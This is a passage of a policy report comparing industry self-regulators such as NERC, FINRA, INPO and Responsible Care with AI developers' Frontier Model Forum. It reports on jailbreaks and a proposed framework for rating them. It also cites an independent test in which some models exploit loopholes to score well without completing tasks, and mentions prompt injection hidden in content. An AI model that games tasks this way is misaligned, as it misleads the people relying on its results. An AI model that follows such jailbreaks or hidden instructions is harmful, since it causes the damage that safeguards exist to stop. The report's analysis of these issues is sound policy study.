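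The change let NERC penalize companies that refused to follow its standards. If a utility fails to follow a standard on computer security, for example, a regional body working under NERC assesses the risk and possible effect on the grid. NERC can then impose a fine or another penalty, which it must send to FERC. FERC says it can approve the penalty, change it, send it back or start its own enforcement action. If the utility does not appeal and FERC does nothing for 30 days, the penalty stands. FERC has held that federal bodies that operate parts of the grid, including divisions of the Army Corps of Engineers, must also comply with the standards.

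FERC staff can also audit the regional bodies to check whether their own audits are thorough. After a serious grid failure, FERC and NERC usually publish a joint report on the causes, according to FERC's enforcement page. The AI industry has had no equivalent duty to investigate accidents jointly and publish the results, although AI developers have as much to learn from each other's failures as utilities do.

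NERC's history offers some support for starting with voluntary standards in AI. By 2005 NERC had been writing standards for almost four decades, so Congress could give legal force to an existing system rather than invent one. But the voluntary period ended in a major blackout that NERC's standards should have helped to prevent. Utilities had a strong interest in avoiding blackouts, and some still neglected the rules when nobody could punish them.

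### What a supervisor can do to a private rule

FERC and the SEC deal differently with a self-regulator that writes weak rules or none. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular matter. If FERC rejects all or part of the proposal, the U.S. Code (2014) requires it to send the standard back to NERC for further work. For example, if FERC orders a standard to protect substations from attack and NERC proposes one that covers only a few of them, FERC can reject it and ask again, but cannot write a tougher version itself. Thomas adds that FERC cannot penalize NERC for an inadequate response.

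The SEC is in a stronger position because it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it supervises. It rarely does so, according to Thomas, but the power gives FINRA a reason to act before the SEC does. The SEC's threat to step in gave the accountants the same reason to act in 1938. Without such pressure, Thomas argues, a self-regulator would serve its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stopping.

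In horse racing, the government supervisor at first had too little power over the private body that wrote the rules. In 2020 Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law and could not question the policy behind it. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not overrule the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) cites this episode as an example of a private body having more say than its supervisor. Congress had already corrected the problem by giving the FTC the same power to change the Authority's rules that the SEC has over FINRA's.

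If a supervisor can rewrite the rules, politicians may use it to take over the drafting. AI safety standards could then change with each new administration. FERC's more limited power protects better against such interference, but it lets the industry delay. Delay is probably the greater danger for AI, because AI changes much faster than the power grid.

### FINRA's record

The most common criticism of FINRA is that it is too lenient with the companies that fund it. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring brokerages over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have also said that it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

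Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, believes its fines are too low. He said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. His opinion deserves more weight than most because he is criticizing the work of a department he led. A firm that saved $10 million a year by understaffing its compliance department and paid a $5 million fine every third year would come out $25 million ahead over three years. AI developers have far more money at stake in a major release, so fines that fail to deter a large brokerage would hardly deter them.

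Under a newer power, FINRA can label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have received the label, based on public records of decided customer complaints, regulatory problems and ties to brokers from firms that FINRA had expelled.

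SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It also worked from public data, and FINRA may have had good reasons not to label some of the 13 firms. One year is a short time to judge a new power. Still, it would be surprising if all 13 were mistakes, and the warning label does not help investors if no firm receives it.

FINRA has shown that it is willing to end careers and close firms. It barred Smith for life, and it tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities over allegations that Alpine had taken more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds. But neither case refutes the whistleblowers' complaint, because neither involved a company anywhere near as large as JPMorgan Chase.

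Some smaller firms accuse FINRA of the opposite fault. Boustead Securities, Sutter Securities and their chief executive sued in April 2026, three months after FINRA filed a public disciplinary complaint against them. They allege that FINRA told Nasdaq not to approve share offerings that Boustead was managing, even before it filed the complaint. They also say the company that processed Sutter's trades stopped doing so after the complaint became public. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, an accusation from a self-regulator can do serious damage before anyone has heard the evidence, and a small firm is less able to survive it than a large one.

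### The constitutional limit on private power

The US Constitution limits Congress's power to give government authority to private bodies. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a government agency carry out the law, but the agency must stay in charge. The Fifth Circuit asks whether the body "functions subordinately" to an agency that has authority over it and oversees its work. Courts largely agree on how the doctrine applies to writing rules but disagree about enforcement, which matters more to FINRA and to anyone who wants to copy it.

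The horse-racing cases have produced the sharpest disagreement. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority's power to write rules was unconstitutional because the FTC could not question the Authority's policy choices. After Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules, the court accepted the rulemaking but struck down the Authority's enforcement powers in 2024. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in June 2025 and told the court to reconsider in light of another case. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again.

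The court objected that the Authority could investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC. In one case, its investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months, and the FTC declined to review the decision. The judges were not satisfied that the FTC could reverse a penalty afterwards. They compared the Authority to car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop speeding drivers and write tickets, and who would still be the ones enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines later.

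The Sixth Circuit has upheld the same statute twice, most recently in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a unanimous court that the Authority is subordinate because the FTC has the final say over rules and enforcement, as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported.

The two courts disagree about when the government has to step in. The Fifth Circuit is right that a later reversal cannot undo a search or give back the months a veterinarian spent out of work. But the Authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, and if the FTC had to approve every investigation and charge in advance, it would need much of the staff and expertise that Congress hoped to find in a private body.

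In FINRA's case, the D.C. Circuit chose a position between these two. Alpine sued to stop FINRA from expelling it through an expedited proceeding, in which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. Alpine argued that Congress had given FINRA too much power if it was private, and that FINRA's hearing officers were improperly appointed if it was part of the government, so it was unlawful either way. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers.

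In November 2024 the three judges agreed that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). They treated expulsion differently from other sanctions because it forces a firm to close, which a later victory at the SEC cannot undo, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains. Two judges left FINRA's other powers in place for the time being. The third, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole expedited proceeding because the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions.

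A self-regulator for AI could face the same limit on its strongest sanction. If it ordered a developer to shut down its only product, the developer could argue that the order, like an expulsion, might destroy the company before any government official had reviewed the case. The supervisor would therefore need either enough technical staff to review such an order within hours or days, or the power to issue the order itself.

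FINRA has withstood the challenges fairly well so far. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, and on the same day FINRA moved to change its rules so that the SEC could review an expulsion before it took effect. In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the remaining claims by Alpine and another brokerage, and ruled that they had to bring their claim that they were entitled to a jury trial directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026).

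The claim to a jury trial may be the more serious threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when the agency seeks civil penalties. Smith lost his case partly because he had never raised this argument before the SEC, but the Sixth Circuit said he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. One of its judges, Eric Murphy, also questioned whether brokers gave up that right by joining FINRA, now that they must join to work at all. Compulsory membership stops firms from opting out, but it also makes FINRA easier to challenge in court.

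FINRA is in one respect better placed than the horse-racing Authority, because the SEC can investigate and sue brokers itself, whereas the Fifth Circuit found that the horse-racing law gave the FTC no power to decide whom to investigate or charge. NERC also has some protection, since FERC can reject a standard that is not in the public interest and review every penalty. But FINRA and NERC both start investigations without asking their supervisors first, which is the part of the horse-racing system that troubled the Fifth Circuit most.

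The Supreme Court may settle the question. In May 2026, Oklahoma and other challengers asked it to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government filed its response in August. Gulf Coast Racing, a challenger in the Fifth Circuit case, has separately asked whether Congress had to follow the constitutional rules on appointments when it gave the Authority its powers. That petition was still pending in September 2026, according to Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the Court's docket. If the justices adopt the Fifth Circuit's view of enforcement, a private body for AI could still propose rules, but a government agency would have to decide whom to investigate and punish.

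## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: industry programmes without legal force

Congress gave FINRA's and NERC's rules the force of law, but the American nuclear and chemical industries tried to raise their safety standards without that help. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and chemical makers adopted a program called Responsible Care ten years later. Reactors have run far more reliably since INPO began its inspections, although other things changed at the same time. Members of Responsible Care cut their toxic emissions no faster than chemical companies that did not join.

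Each program followed a disaster at one company that hurt the whole industry. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and nuclear development in the United States stopped. In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the American public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so companies with clean safety records suffered too.

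### Free riding

Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to self-regulate. When one firm's accident harms every firm, they all benefit from one another's precautions, but that doesn't give any of them enough reason to pay for its own. A firm that benefits from others' precautions and skips its own is free riding.

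Suppose an industry has ten firms, and each can spend $4 million on a safeguard that makes a disaster less likely. Each safeguard is worth $1 million to every firm, including the one that pays for it. If all ten firms install it, each gets $10 million of benefit for $4 million and comes out $6 million ahead. But a firm does $3 million better by refusing, whatever the others do, because its own safeguard costs $4 million and brings it only $1 million of benefit. If the other nine comply, it still gets $9 million of benefit for nothing. The industry gets no protection if every firm refuses for this reason, and a firm will comply only if refusing costs it more than $3 million.

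That cost has to fall on the firm that refuses. Suppose Congress threatens the whole industry with an expensive new law unless most firms install the safeguard. All ten firms want to avoid the law, but one firm's decision will rarely determine whether it passes, so each is still tempted to leave the work to the others. Fear of regulation can therefore lead firms to start a program that they don't then follow.

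A very large firm may adopt a safeguard without the threat of a penalty. If one firm made up half the industry, it would receive $5 million of the $10 million benefit from its own safeguard, which is more than the $4 million cost. King and Lenox think DuPont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it would have joined Responsible Care whatever the other firms did.

### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

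INPO's formal structure does not look very independent of the industry. The industry helps write INPO's standards and funds it through dues, and in 2007 all 14 of its directors were chief executives or presidents of member utilities, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Unlike FINRA, it has no public majority on its board, only an advisory council drawn mainly from outside the industry. Yet as of 2007, every company that operated a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to INPO continuously since it began.

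About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people inspects each plant. The team includes INPO employees and experienced operators from other utilities. They study the plant's data before arriving, then watch the staff run and maintain the reactor and do simulator exercises. They judge the staff against INPO's written objectives, which often go beyond what federal regulations require.

Utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, many of them on these inspections. INPO also has about 60 people on longer loan from the industry, alongside a staff of 300 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Visiting inspectors know the work well enough to notice shortcuts that an outsider might miss, and they can take good ideas back to their own plants.

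At the end of the visit, the team meets the utility's chief executive and gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means that the plant's margin of safety has shrunk substantially. The utility has to respond with specific corrections, and later teams check whether they worked. INPO said in 2007 that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

INPO and its members keep the ratings and reports from the public. This probably makes the inspectors blunter and the plant's staff more candid, because they don't expect their words to be published. But people who live near a plant cannot find out that it received a 4.

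### What a utility would lose by refusing

Industry leaders credit INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) also credits harsh but private reviews, rather than federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. This explanation seems incomplete, because an executive can ignore a bad rating that has no consequences. A utility that ignored INPO could lose its insurance or draw the federal regulator's attention.

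Utilities buy property insurance for their reactors from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers essentially the entire American market, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). INPO's members let it share their inspection reports with NEIL, which checks them for problems that could make a plant uninsurable. INPO can also suspend a member that refuses to fix a serious problem, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

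The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO normally shares its findings about a plant only with the utility, though it encourages plants to let the NRC read them on site. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require the utility to report, it has to make sure the NRC is told. King and Lenox found that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

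In the example, a utility would pay for the safeguard only if refusing would cost it more than $3 million. A reactor without insurance or under a shutdown order would cost its owner far more than that, and the owner could not pass the loss on to the other utilities.

Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO and has little respect for the NRC, puts more weight on the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. He argues that it made the plants insurers of each other, and that their owners realized this only after Three Mile Island. The law helps explain why utilities wanted their neighbors to be careful. But because they all share the liability, each utility is still tempted to let the others pay for precautions. The threat to its own insurance and license deters it from doing so.

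### How much credit INPO deserves

The best-known account of INPO is Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. It draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe the industry's appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and INPO's part in changing them. Rees regarded INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. He also recognized how much it owed to the NRC, which he later called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

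INPO's own figures support his account. In the early 1980s the typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s level.

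These figures cannot separate INPO's effect from that of other changes after 1979. The accident also brought more federal regulation and stricter enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. Utilities earn more when their reactors run, so they would have tried to reduce downtime even without INPO. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem is typical of self-regulation in industries with few companies.

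Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a reactor can run at full power while a dangerous fault develops. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have serious damage to its reactor vessel lid. Lyman (2009) called this the most severe near miss of recent years and criticized the NRC for letting the plant delay a shutdown for leak inspections. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and had every American plant study the case. The inspections, the insurer and the regulator had been in place for years, but none of them caught the problem in time. INPO very likely deserves some credit for the industry's improvement, since its teams followed up specific faults at each plant, but nobody can say how much.

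### Responsible Care

Responsible Care had none of INPO's leverage. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, adopted the program in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. By the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. Each member accepted ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as worker safety, pollution and planning with a plant's neighbors for emergencies.

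The codes described what companies should do but set no targets for the results. For example, the pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Companies graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the lack of punishment, because it often limits how competitors can punish each other for breaking an agreement.

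A member that did nothing therefore risked little more than embarrassment in front of other members, but it still benefited from belonging. After an accident, for instance, it could cite Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

### What King and Lenox found

King and Lenox could test the program because factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members of the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities.

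King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Because large plants emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, they then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size, and the main outcome was how much that score improved from one year to the next.

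Between 1990 and 1996, members of Responsible Care improved by 0.045 points a year less than comparable non-members. The gap was small, about 6% of the standard deviation of firms' scores. It was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a second one, which relied on firms that joined or left the program during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the program made its members worse. They were more confident that it had not made them better, because every estimate showed members improving less than non-members.

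A comparison with the years before the program gave a similar result. Toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members improve more than members, perhaps by drawing the attention of activists and regulators to them.

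They attribute the members' poor showing to free riding. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, probably because they had more to gain from the program's reputation. Outsiders could not easily tell which members did the work and which didn't. The association held thousands of meetings a year where good performers could put pressure on bad ones, but these were not enough to prevent free riding.

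The program may still have achieved its other purpose of improving the industry's image. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major crisis in the industry, and less once the program existed. The two studies suggest that Responsible Care protected its members from the effects of each other's accidents without making them clean up any faster. A standards body for AI could fail in the same way if it reassured the public enough to relieve the pressure on developers without changing their practices.

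Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized King and Lenox's method. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to reduce, they would have lagged behind the others even if the program had helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted the data used to adjust for changes in output, since a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the figure as 0.8, 8 or 80.

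They dealt with the first problem by predicting membership from facts that should not affect pollution at the plant in question, such as the regulations that applied to the company's other plants. Their published estimate, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. They also found signs that companies with more difficulty reducing pollution were more likely to join. Correcting for this worked in the program's favor, but they still found that membership increased pollution.

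The program may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants, and Li and Khanna, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, list that study among those that found an improvement. An improvement would make sense, because an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment. In the example, a safeguard against explosions might be worth $3 million to the firm that installs it, rather than $1 million, so even a mild penalty would be enough.

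### Outside certification

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to inspect companies and impose sanctions. Terry Yosie, the program's vice president, pointed out in response in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. The association was already moving toward outside checks, and from 2005 every member also had to hire outside auditors to certify its system, with the first audits due by the end of 2007.

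Certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. The studies may have missed a small benefit, and certification had less to improve because by 2002 the law already covered many of the program's requirements.

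The auditors' task was probably a bigger problem. They certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions. An auditor could likewise certify that an AI developer has a safety framework and follows it, without finding out whether the developer's models are safe.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programs need impartial checks and also need to discipline their members, using pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. Certification gave Responsible Care better checks, but the association could do no more than expel a company that failed them.

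### How far AI developers share the nuclear operators' position

A serious AI accident would probably hurt every frontier developer, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator. Many people do not distinguish much between companies' models, and legislators frightened by one developer would likely restrict them all. The small number of developers also helps. If four equal firms shared the $10 million benefit in the example, each would get $2.5 million from its own safeguard, and a penalty of just over $1.5 million would be enough to make it comply.

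Competition has the opposite effect. Regulation limited competition between electric utilities in INPO's early years, so they had little to gain from each other's troubles. AI developers sell to the same customers, and one developer's accident could bring its rivals new business as well as new regulation. Safeguards can also delay a release. If the delay cost a developer $5 million in lost sales on top of the $4 million for the safeguard, the penalty would have to exceed $6.5 million.

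Trade secrets would make INPO's inspections hard to copy in AI. Utilities let engineers from other companies examine their plants, and they kept sharing safety information even after parts of the electricity market opened to competition, because they could withhold commercially sensitive information such as costs and sales data. An AI developer cannot separate safety information from trade secrets so easily, because the way it trains and tests a model often gives it an advantage. A body for AI would therefore need its own permanent inspectors, with limits on when they could go to work for a rival. Developers already have a group for sharing safety information, the Frontier Model Forum, but the chemical makers' experience suggests that meetings alone will not stop free riding.

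Foreign rivals are another difficulty. A utility cannot avoid the NRC by supplying American customers from a reactor abroad, but a foreign AI developer can offer its model to them over the internet. It could stay out of an American standards body, save the cost of complying, and still cause an accident that hurts everyone. Nuclear operators also had to worry about accidents abroad. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose international teams inspect each American plant about every six years. However, they were not competing with foreign plants for customers, so they gave up less by cooperating than AI developers would.

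INPO also has many similar plants to compare. American utilities received 33 inspections in 2006, and an inspector who has seen a dozen control rooms can recognize a badly run one. There are few frontier developers, and their systems change with each new model, so a rating from 1 to 5 would mean less. It would also be harder to find out whether the standards worked. King and Lenox needed data on thousands of facilities and a federal database to show that Responsible Care was not working. With five or six developers, it could take years to prove that a standards body was failing.

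The biggest difference may be what a developer would lose by refusing. AI developers do not depend on one insurer that reads their inspection reports. Large customers could play part of that role by refusing to buy from a developer that fails an inspection, though each would be tempted to buy the better or cheaper model anyway. A government agency that could block a release would be closer to the backing INPO had. Without such a penalty, fear of a shared disaster is unlikely to be enough to make developers comply, just as it was not enough for electric utilities while NERC's standards were voluntary.

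## The Frontier Model Forum: what AI developers have shared so far

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on the safety of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is probably the industry's closest equivalent to the organization O'Reilly proposed, because the leading developers already use it to compare practices, though no law requires them to take part.

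### Members, money and control

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer several months behind the leaders could therefore still qualify. The *Membership* page lists the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. It doesn't list SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

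Members' fees pay for the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The report doesn't give the number of staff, but $3 million would pay for only 15 people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for other expenses, compared with INPO's staff of 300.

The Forum's board has one representative from each member and no outsiders. INPO's directors ran the utilities and could order changes at their plants, whereas four of the Forum's six directors work in policy or public affairs. The founders promised an advisory board within months (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*), but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the board.

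The Forum says it does not lobby. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organization to influence policy can count as lobbying. The Forum has since testified to Congress and commented on several government drafts. None of this is improper, and officials need the companies' expertise, but they are getting it from a body that the companies control.

### What the Forum has published

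By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list included 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The first brief, from October 2023, explained what red teaming is. Others cover subjects such as securing AI agents and counting the computing power used in training.

Some of the briefs deal with questions a standard-setter would have to answer. A non-binding brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a developer should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts and those it should keep private. This was an early attempt to settle, for one kind of risk, the debate O'Reilly expected over what to make public. Two months later, another non-binding brief described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

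The Forum has also helped pay for new tests. Its founders and several philanthropies set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in 2023, and the Forum now manages it. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Companies, regulators and academics can all use the test, so it may help developers outside the Forum as much as members.

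In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. Developers could call a jailbreak "successful" if it only gets a model to print malicious code that anyone can already find online, but one that lets a beginner use the model to break into a hospital's network is far more dangerous. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a rating that combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker can use the technique and how easily someone could discover it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to score software flaws.

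Government pressure probably helped bring this about. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable model went off the market after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* noted that nobody outside knew whether the jailbreak was severe, and cited a Politico report that Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for judging such cases. When Anthropic brought the model back, it published an early draft of its own severity scale, which it had been working on with partner companies.

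The Forum's version is still preliminary, and the Forum invited public comments on it until December 21, 2026. The Forum also plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If one assessor rates a jailbreak as minor and another as severe, the scale will not help anyone compare developers.

### What members tell each other in private

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says it covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Suppose Microsoft discovers a prompt that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Microsoft can send the prompt to the other five members, and they can check their own models and block it before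 an attacker tries it. They may use the information only for listed safety purposes, so they could not use Microsoft's prompt to promote their own products.

The agreement is voluntary, so a member can free ride by keeping quiet about a serious flaw while it receives the others' warnings.

Members have used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026. The Forum drew on this material to write guidance on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" across the member firms.

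Neither document reports how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them or how quickly the recipients fixed their models. There is good reason to keep the details secret, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. The Forum also argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or lawsuits. But it could publish totals without revealing anything dangerous. Outsiders currently have to rely on the Forum's own account of whether the system works. If they knew, for example, that members had exchanged 40 warnings in a year and fixed 35 of the flaws within a month, they could tell that it was working.

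In 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information to detect "adversarial distillation". A company that does this sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, in breach of the rival's terms of service. This is partly a safety issue, because the copies may lack the original's safeguards. But each developer also has a strong commercial reason to stop others from copying its product, so cooperation on copying is weak evidence that the same companies would share information that could cost them sales.

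Independent tests suggest that members' models still behave very differently. Late in 2026 the safety company Gray Swan compared how often models exploit loopholes to score well on a task without completing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they read. The information-sharing agreement covers a narrower set of dangers, so these results are a poor test of it, but they show that membership has not given the companies a common level of safety.

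### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that spread from one developer to the rest. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks that February, so the deadline probably helped.

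The frameworks now have much in common. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes their usual parts. A developer names the most serious risks, sets a capability threshold for each, tests whether its models have reached it, and adds safeguards if they have. Every member's framework treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The format has become standard enough for the evaluation group METR (2025) to publish a template for developers to fill in, though METR does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

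The thresholds are less alike. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model crossed a threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under Meta's framework of the same year, a model reached the highest threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that gives such help, a new model with the same abilities would still cross OpenAI's threshold, because the comparison is with 2021. It might stay below Meta's, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead.

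Developers also differed in what they would do when a model crossed a threshold. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level until it could reduce the risk. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a model at its "High" level, but required them during development only at its "Critical" level. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

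Anthropic had made the firmest promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with one that dropped this pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

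The change has a reasonable defense. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole burden, and the danger remains if its rivals carry on. An honest statement of what Anthropic would do is also more useful than a promise it would break. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when developers are under the most pressure to neglect safety. Anthropic also needed nobody's permission to make the change. An AI developer can rewrite its own safety rules whenever they become inconvenient, while firms subject to FINRA or FASB rules can't rewrite those rules themselves.

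California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits this freedom a little. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They can still change it, but must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days. The public can therefore see when a developer weakens its framework, but the law doesn't prevent this. Preventing it would take a rule that covers all the main developers at once, and an agreement among them on such a rule raises antitrust problems.

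### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts use two tests. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

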